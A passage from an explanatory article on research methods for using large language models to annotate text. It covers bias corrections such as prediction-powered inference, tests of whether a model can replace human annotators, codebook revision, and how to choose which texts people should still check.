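GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better, but how much better is unclear because the gains were already shrinking as models grew. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters in Llama 3.1 lowered the risk only from 36.6% to 31.6%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the detection of a real effect in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 40% on average.

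High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. High agreement between human annotators did not predict a low risk either.

Baumann and colleagues ran another regression to find what predicts a wrong conclusion, but it explained only 15% of the variation. Of that explained variation, 57% came from whether the human labels showed a significant difference, 21% from the task, 10% from how close the result was to the significance threshold, and 8% from F1. Prompt style, meaning whether the prompt was detailed and whether it included worked examples, accounted for less than 1%.

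Prompts still matter. A good prompt can raise F1, which the analysis counted separately, and a small change in wording can change an individual result. A researcher free to choose among the tested models and prompts could have obtained a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and a significant result in the wrong direction for 68% of those where one did. In business research, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that minor choices such as the model or the phrasing of the prompt could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

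Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts before the analysis and reporting every combination tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to use the next model released, which nobody can have tried yet. One of its test cases uses peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so any analysis that finds many AI-written reviews must be wrong. Registration makes it harder to choose a convenient result, but the registered model may still be biased.

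### Correcting an average

Human labels can remove the bias. The simplest case is estimating an average, such as the share of phrases that belong to an entity type. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average model label on all texts. They then add the average of the human label minus the model label on a random sample that people have checked:

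θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

N is the number of texts in the large collection, n is the number of checked texts, f is the model's label and Y is the human label. The first part is precise but may be biased, and the second part estimates the bias. The result is right on average, however bad the model is. Survey statisticians have long used the same idea, which they call the "difference estimator". The labels can be ones and zeros, or counts such as the number of companies named in an article.

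Take again a type that makes up 1% of phrases, and a model that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The model flags 2.9% of all phrases, mostly wrongly. If people check 1,000 random phrases, they should find roughly:

| Result of the check | Number of phrases | Human minus model label |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 9 | 0 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | −1 |
| Missed | 1 | +1 |
| Correctly unflagged | 970 | 0 |

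The differences add up to −19, or −1.9% of the sample, which corrects the estimate from 2.9% to 1%.

The estimate is right on average, but any one sample may contain more or fewer errors than expected. The standard error measures this uncertainty:

SE = √( Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N )

In a very large collection, the second term is almost zero, and the standard error is √(0.0204/1,000), or 0.45 percentage points. The 1,000 human labels alone give a standard error of √(0.0099/1,000), or 0.31 points, so the corrected estimate is less precise than one made without the model.

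This happens because the human-only estimate depends on the number of true cases in the sample, about ten, while the corrected estimate depends mainly on the number of false flags, about 20, and that number varies more from sample to sample. The correction works much better for common types. If the type made up 20% of phrases, the same model would reduce the standard error from 1.26 points to 0.60.

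### Giving the model less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by adding a weight, λ:

θ̂ = average human label on the sample + λ × (average model label on all texts − average model label on the sample)

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original correction. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, because the two model averages differ only by chance. For a large collection, the most precise choice is:

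λ = Cov(Y, f) / Var(f)

For the rare type, λ is 0.0087/0.0280, or 0.31, because a flagged phrase has a 31% chance of belonging to the type and an unflagged one has a 0.1% chance. Each flag therefore raises the expected number of cases by about 0.31.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 2.9% | almost 0 |
| Human labels alone | 1.0% | 0.31 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 1.0% | 0.45 points |
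| Weighted correction (λ = 0.31) | 1.0% | 0.27 points |

The weighted correction makes the 1,000 human labels as informative as about 1,380 would be on their own. Researchers have to estimate λ from the checked sample, so the guarantee that the model can't make the estimate worse holds only for reasonably large samples.

For a large collection, the share of human labels saved is the square of the correlation between model and human labels. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81%, but a correlation of 0.5 saves only 25%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning how many human labels a study needs. It warns that researchers who treat model labels as gold labels will overestimate their chance of detecting an effect.

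### Correcting a regression

Design-based supervised learning extends the correction to regressions in which the label is the outcome. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, describe the steps:

1. The researcher selects texts at random for experts to label. Each text must have a known probability π of selection, and π must be above zero.
2. A program learns to predict the expert label from the model's label and other information about the text. It makes each prediction, g, using expert labels from other texts only.
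3. The program gives every text a corrected value, Ỹ = g + (R/π) × (Y − g), where R is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 otherwise.
4. The regression uses Ỹ in place of the label.

For example, suppose a model wrongly flags 100 texts and an expert checks one of them, so π is 1%. If g equals the model's label, the 99 unchecked texts keep the value 1, and the checked text gets 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99. That value makes no sense as a label, but it exactly cancels the 99 unchecked false flags. In practice, g is fitted to weight the model's labels according to their accuracy, much as λ is.

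This solves the problem in the hospital example because, on average, Ỹ equals the correct label at every value of the explanatory variables. In a simulation with 90% accurate labels, Egami and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals from an uncorrected regression contained the true value only 40% of the time. The corrected intervals did not have this problem.

They then tested the method on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, using GPT-3 to label whether each bill was about the economy. The regression related this label to the party, chamber and ideology of the bill's sponsor. Only the corrected regression and the one that used expert labels alone gave reliable confidence intervals. When half the bills were about the economy, the correction reduced the typical error by 14% compared with expert labels alone, and by 31% when GPT-3's prompt included five examples.

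The gains depend on the model's accuracy. These are results for estimating how common each category is, with 100 expert labels. The typical errors are in percentage points:

| Task | Model's accuracy | Error, model alone | Error, experts alone | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

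On emotion, estimates from the model's labels alone had the smallest typical error, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the right value only 67% of the time, so a researcher could not have used the intervals to judge how far to trust the estimates.

The correction also requires the checked texts to be independent of the labelling system. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that confidence intervals become too narrow if the same data are used both to train the model and to correct it. An annotation project should therefore not use its checked texts as prompt examples or to choose between prompts. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend a test set that is balanced across categories. Such a set is useful for measuring accuracy, but is suitable for these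 corrections only if the researcher knows each text's probability of selection.

### Choosing which texts to check

The selection probabilities can differ between phrases as long as they are known. For the 1% type, checking 500 flagged and 500 unflagged phrases would reduce the standard error to about 0.15 points, compared with 0.27 for the weighted correction with a random sample. But the 500 unflagged phrases would usually contain no missed cases, and an ordinary confidence interval would then be too narrow.

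*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines this problem when the label is an explanatory variable. In its data, 13% of postings belonged to the category of interest, and the model missed 55% of them. A random sample of 250 would contain only about 18 missed cases, and the precision of the corrected estimate depends on those few. Removing the missed cases eliminated the whole bias, but removing the false flags did not reduce it, so the errors that are easiest to check may not be the ones that distort the result.

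*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) presents confidence-driven inference, a method that directs the human checks to texts where the model is likely to be wrong. The model labels each text and then outputs its confidence in the label. A program uses the first human checks to learn how confidence relates to error, and then selects texts with larger expected errors more often. The final estimate adjusts for the unequal selection and includes the weight λ.

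They tested the method with GPT-4o and 500 human labels. A gain of 30% in the table means that the result was as precise as one from 650 human labels alone. The confidence intervals were meant to contain the right value 90% of the time:

| Quantity estimated | Model alone: intervals containing the right value | Gain, random checks and λ = 1 | Gain, confidence-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 52% | −17% | 30% |
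| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | 69% | −8% | 319% |
| Link between affirming words and views on global warming | 0% | 14% | 103% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 2% | 21% | 30% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 90% | 61% | 64% |

The negative figures show that the problem with the unweighted correction also occurs in real data. GPT-4o's labels matched people's labels most closely in the global warming task, with a kappa of 0.57. Yet its labels alone indicated that words such as "expert" and "proven" were more common in headlines expressing concern about global warming, when they were less common.

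A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to which of its labels are wrong. Misleading confidence scores don't bias the estimate here, but they reduce its precision, and it can end up less precise than with random checks. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probability for every label, rather than only its top choice, can make a corrected regression more efficient.

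*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that uses three or more imperfect labellers instead of gold labels, which could help where expert labels are unavailable. But any such method has to make assumptions about how the labellers' errors are related, and language models share many errors. It would be risky to rely on such a method without checking at least a small sample of the labels.

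### Fewer false positives, more missed effects

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce wrong conclusions. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised it to 30–40%.

Design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference also reduced false positives. Confidence-driven inference brought the false positive rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with using the same human and model labels uncorrected. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels.

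The corrections miss real effects because a hundred human labels contain little information, and a valid confidence interval has to be wide enough to reflect that. Analyses with uncorrected labels find more real effects partly because they produce more significant results overall, including false positives.

It is more surprising that human labels alone did better than corrected model labels, given the gains that Gligorić and colleagues found. One likely reason is that many of the models' labels correlated only weakly with the human ones, so adding them could help little. Some of the collections also had fewer than 2,000 texts, so after people had labelled 1,000, few were left for a model to label. Corrections should help more with a current model and a collection of a million texts.

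Baumann and colleagues suggest combining human and model labels without a correction in studies where missing a real effect is worse than finding a false one, and they give replications as an example. With a false-positive rate of 30% or more, this approach seems acceptable for deciding what to investigate next, but not for confirming an earlier finding.

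## When may a model replace human annotators?

A model can reasonably replace a human annotator on a task if replacing one person's labels with the model's leaves agreement within a group of annotators about as high as before. In a large November 2026 test of this kind, models met that standard in just under half of the cases, even with the best prompt for each model. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a project has to run the test on its own texts. People also need to keep checking a random sample afterwards, because the test can't detect mistakes that people and models share.

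### Why a score is not enough

A model that matches a person's labels only half the time on a five-point scale may do as well as a second person would. For *NEPSEE*, the Nepali sentiment benchmark, two annotators independently rated the same sentences. They chose the same point on the scale for 49.5% of the sentences, though they gave opposite sentiments for only 2.4%.

Comparing the model with a majority label doesn't solve the problem, because individual people also differ from the majority, and how often they do so varies by task. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a model to classify what chatbots do with a claim when a user disputes it. Kappa between the model and an expert was only 0.52, but kappa between two experts was 0.54.

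Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that there is no accepted F1 at which a model becomes good enough to replace human annotators. They propose comparing the model with each human annotator instead.

### Leaving out one annotator at a time

The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, needs at least three people who have labelled the same random sample. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough. It works like this:

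1. Set one person aside. For each item, measure how well the model's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well the absent person's label matches them.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model matches at least as well as the person (ρ_model), and the share on which the person matches at least as well as the model (ρ_person). Ties count towards both.
3. Allow the model a margin, ε, because it is cheaper. The model beats this person if a t-test shows that ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε.
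4. Repeat this for every person, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests.
5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose two annotators and the model label the White House as an organisation in the sentence "The White House announced a new policy", while a third annotator labels it as a location. When the third annotator is set aside, the model matches both remaining annotators and the third annotator matches neither, so the model does better. When the first annotator is set aside, the model and that annotator each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

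Suppose that, over 100 items, a person is closer to the others on 14, the model is closer on 10, and they tie on 76. With ties counted for both, the person's share is 0.90 and the model's is 0.86. Although the model did slightly worse than the person, it wins with a margin of 0.2 (p is about 0.001), but not with a margin of 0.1 (p is about 0.11).

The choice of margin can decide whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. In their experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05. Experts get the largest margin because they are expensive and reliable, but mistakes often do the most harm on expert tasks. A project should consider that harm when choosing its margin, and should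 choose before anyone sees the results.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, and at least one passed on nine of ten datasets. A model could pass on a whole dataset but fail on part of it, so testing each category separately is safer. When rating photographs of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on colour but had trouble with shape, such as irregular borders.

The test can also mislead when some labels are much more common than others. In one dataset, people gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a weak model, passed the test for consistency because it gave top scores about as often, while better models failed. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight. The problem is extreme in NER, where most words lie outside any entity, and a model that marked nothing would tie with people on nearly all of those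 words. Comparing entity spans instead of words, one entity type at a time, would avoid this.

### Swapping one label

The alt-test works only if each person labels many of the same items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated just ten pairs each, which was too few to test the model against any one of them. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, who include all three creators of the original test, removed this requirement. Their version needs at least three human labels per item but ignores who gave them:

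1. Draw items at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original.
2. For each item, draw three human labels. Then make a copy of this trio in which the model's label replaces one of them.
3. Calculate the agreement within the human trios and within the mixed trios.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times. The model passes if the mixed trios stay within a set margin of the human ones in at least 95% of the repeats.

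The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of annotators. The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

The swap may therefore increase disagreement by at most a tenth. In labeling the sentiment of restaurant reviews, human agreement was 0.72, so the margin was 0.028 and the mixed trios had to stay reliably above 0.692. All 11 models passed, with agreement of 0.77 to 0.79. On a dataset about loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, so the margin was only 0.01, and even the best model brought agreement down to 0.61.

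Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, for a total of 201 model-dataset pairings. With the default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, 71 pairings (35%) passed, and with each model's best prompt, 95 (47%) passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, replacing a person with the model increased agreement, which suggests that the model was better than another annotator from the same pool.

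The figure of 95 is generous, because each model had up to five attempts. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which applied the alt-test to grading student answers in economics and medicine, shows how much this can matter. Some combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of the 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of all the combinations did. Picking a combination because it passed carries the same risk that Baumann and colleagues found when researchers can choose among models and prompts. A project should choose its prompt using one sample and run the test on another.

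About 100 items are often enough for the test. In simulations with 100 items, it accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the human annotators, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate models. One real dataset, of photographs, had independent correct answers. On that dataset, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations.

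When people hardly agree, even random labels can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. A model can also pass overall but fit some groups of people poorly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with the whole pool of annotators, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed with Latinx annotators. The test in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) may be better for projects that aim to preserve the variety of human opinion. It requires a model to blend into the group of annotators, so a model that makes the labels much more uniform fails.

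None of these datasets involves marking spans. For NER, Blevins and colleagues found a gap between models and people on 19 datasets that is too wide to need a formal test. Where the gap is narrower, a project could adapt either test by using the F1 between two annotators' spans as the measure of agreement.

### The case for the models

The best evidence that models can already match human annotators comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent. For each task, 13 models and three PhD students labelled the same 100 texts using the same written codebook. The study also used 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one task.

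| | Seven tasks where people agreed more | Seven tasks where people agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the students (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Agreement between models and students (alpha) | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Models' match with one student when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models' match with one student when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |

(The second row leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse.)

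The models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, and much better than the crowd workers did. The models also disagreed with each other mostly about texts that divided the students. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. This is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the tasks with higher human agreement, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 when the students were unanimous and 0.250 when they weren't.

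They conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the codebook, so a human label should not automatically take precedence over a model's. If so, a clearer codebook should help both humans and models. They tested this on the task of labeling whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises discussed an adversary's domestic politics. The revised codebook had clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between the students and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

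Human annotators are sometimes wrong. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that three models given the same detailed definitions of harmful conversations were unanimous more often than three people were. In some of the cases where the models and people differed, the people had assigned a conversation to one category when the task was to judge each category separately.

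### What equal agreement can hide

The human standard in the political science study was fairly low. The three students were the study's authors, had no practice or training in the individual tasks, and did not discuss difficult cases. This was meant to give people and models the same information, but it makes the people easier to match. Training can raise the standard considerably. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, report that the original coders for a codebook on how politicians claim credit for European Union decisions reached an agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders with only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A model that matches untrained readers of a codebook may still be well below a trained team.

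The tasks in the main study were also simple, with two possible answers, and GPT-5.5 helped to write the codebooks. Nakamura and colleagues addressed both points by repeating the comparison with three codebooks that other researchers had written. One has 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at 0.64 and 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the students. This is good evidence that the result extends beyond yes-or-no questions, but it comes from 100 texts. Marking spans would also add boundary errors, which models often make.

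Similar levels of agreement can also hide differences in how a model and experts assign labels. In the study of disputed claims, the model agreed with an expert nearly as well as a second expert did. But when both experts chose the same outcome out of four, the model matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the outcomes into two, keeping the claim or dropping it, raised this to 85.2%. The model apparently drew the finer distinctions differently from both experts.

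The most serious objection is that people and models may share a bias. If both misread a text in the same way, every measure of agreement will look excellent. Omar and colleagues accept that their test can't detect a shared bias. Models also share many errors with each other.

The problem may appear in Nakamura and colleagues' own check with subject experts. On the texts where the models agreed most, 98.6% of their labels matched each other, but only 89.5% matched the experts'. The experts matched each other 93.3% of the time. The check used only ten such texts from each of two studies, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

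*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models can agree and still be wrong. Four open models searched 15,600 company filings for a certain kind of numerical limit in the debt agreements described there. When all four reported that a filing contained none, they were wrong about one time in twenty. Gun traced all 16 misses in the sample to rules that the models shared, such as the rule for which parts of a filing they received, so a fifth model under the same rules would probably not have helped.

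Passing a replacement test also doesn't make a model's labels safe for comparing groups, because both tests measure how well the model does across the whole sample. Such comparisons still need a correction based on human labels.

### How one vague category misleads several models

Tai and Li offer a way to find out whether the codebook is to blame for an error. Researchers first look for categories with low scores and pairs that the model often confuses. They then read five to ten texts for each frequent confusion and decide on the cause:

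| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The codebook clearly supports the human label | Improve the prompt or the model |
| Wrong or inconsistent human label | The codebook supports the model, or similar texts have different labels | Review the human labels |
| Flaw in the codebook | The rules are incomplete or contradictory, but existing definitions can settle the matter | Rewrite the rule |
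| Unsettled concept | Only a new criterion would settle the matter | Ask subject experts |

When Llama 3.3 70B applied a 12-category codebook for political violence in Pakistan, its F1 was lowest for the "Other" category, at 0.40. The model labelled 30% of the "Other" reports as assassinations.

The codebook's definitions made this mistake easy. It defined "Other" mostly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere. It defined an assassination as a deliberate attack on a particular person, but also included any case where someone found a body with bullet wounds. An unexplained killing could therefore fit both categories.

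The new wording specifies when "Other" applies and requires some evidence that the killers singled out the victim. On 1,045 reports not used in the revision, F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. F1 for riots also rose, from 0.73 to 0.77, although that entry was unchanged. This is probably because the model stopped labeling some riots as "Other".

Gemma 4 31B, a model from a different company, had trouble with the same boundary, and the new wording raised its F1 for "Other" by five points. Two models can therefore agree on a wrong label because both follow the same bad instruction. But a revision that helps one model may not help another. In the codebook on credit claiming, a change based on Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 4.4 points but lowered Llama's macro-F1 by 3.5. A project that switches models should recheck its codebook.

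Tai and Li did not add a rule for another weak category, government attacks on civilians, because human annotators had given different labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses. A new rule might have raised F1, but only by fitting the codebook to inconsistent labels.

### Which texts people should still label

This evidence supports a procedure in which people do less labelling but at more carefully chosen points:

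1. Two or more people independently label a small random sample, compare their answers and revise the codebook. Several models then label more texts, and people read the ones on which the models disagree, because these are the most likely to reveal unclear rules.
2. The project chooses a model and a prompt. Three people label a new random sample of 100 to 200 items without seeing the model's labels, and the project runs a replacement test.
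3. If the model passes, it labels the whole collection, and at least two other models label it too. People check the texts on which the models disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree.

If the model fails, its labels may still be useful as a first draft for people to correct, or in statistical methods that correct for errors.

Projects often leave out the random sample in the last step, because checking disputed texts finds more errors per text. For example, nobody checked the 11,161 unanimous labels in the accounting data of Akasukpe and colleagues. If 5% of them were wrong, as in Gun's filings, the data would contain about 560 undetected errors.

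Suppose the models disagree on 1,500 of 10,000 texts. The majority label is wrong for 35% of these and for 5% of the rest:

| | Texts | Wrong labels | Texts people check | Wrong labels they find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 1,500 | 525 | 1,500 | 525 |
| Models agree | 8,500 | 425 | 300 at random | about 15 |

The random check fixes very few labels, but it provides an estimate of how many errors remain. Finding 15 errors in 300 texts means that between 3% and 8% of the agreed labels are probably wrong, or roughly 260 to 690 texts. Finding none would have put the error rate below about 1%. A project that checked only the disputed texts could not distinguish these cases.

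Because each of the 8,500 texts had the same known chance of selection, researchers can also use these checks to correct averages and regressions.

Random selection can be a reasonable choice even when the labels are for training a classifier. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared random selection with four strategies for picking the most useful TikTok texts to label for hate speech detection. None of the strategies reliably did better, whether people or models supplied the labels.

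Some disputed texts will have no single right answer even under a good codebook, and for these Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 100 of 1,000 texts are ambiguous and 250 of the others belong to a category, the category's share is between 25% and 35%. People can judge ambiguity in a random subset, and disagreement between models helps estimate it for the rest. It is safer to count doubtful texts as ambiguous, because this only widens the range, while missing an ambiguous text can make it too narrow.
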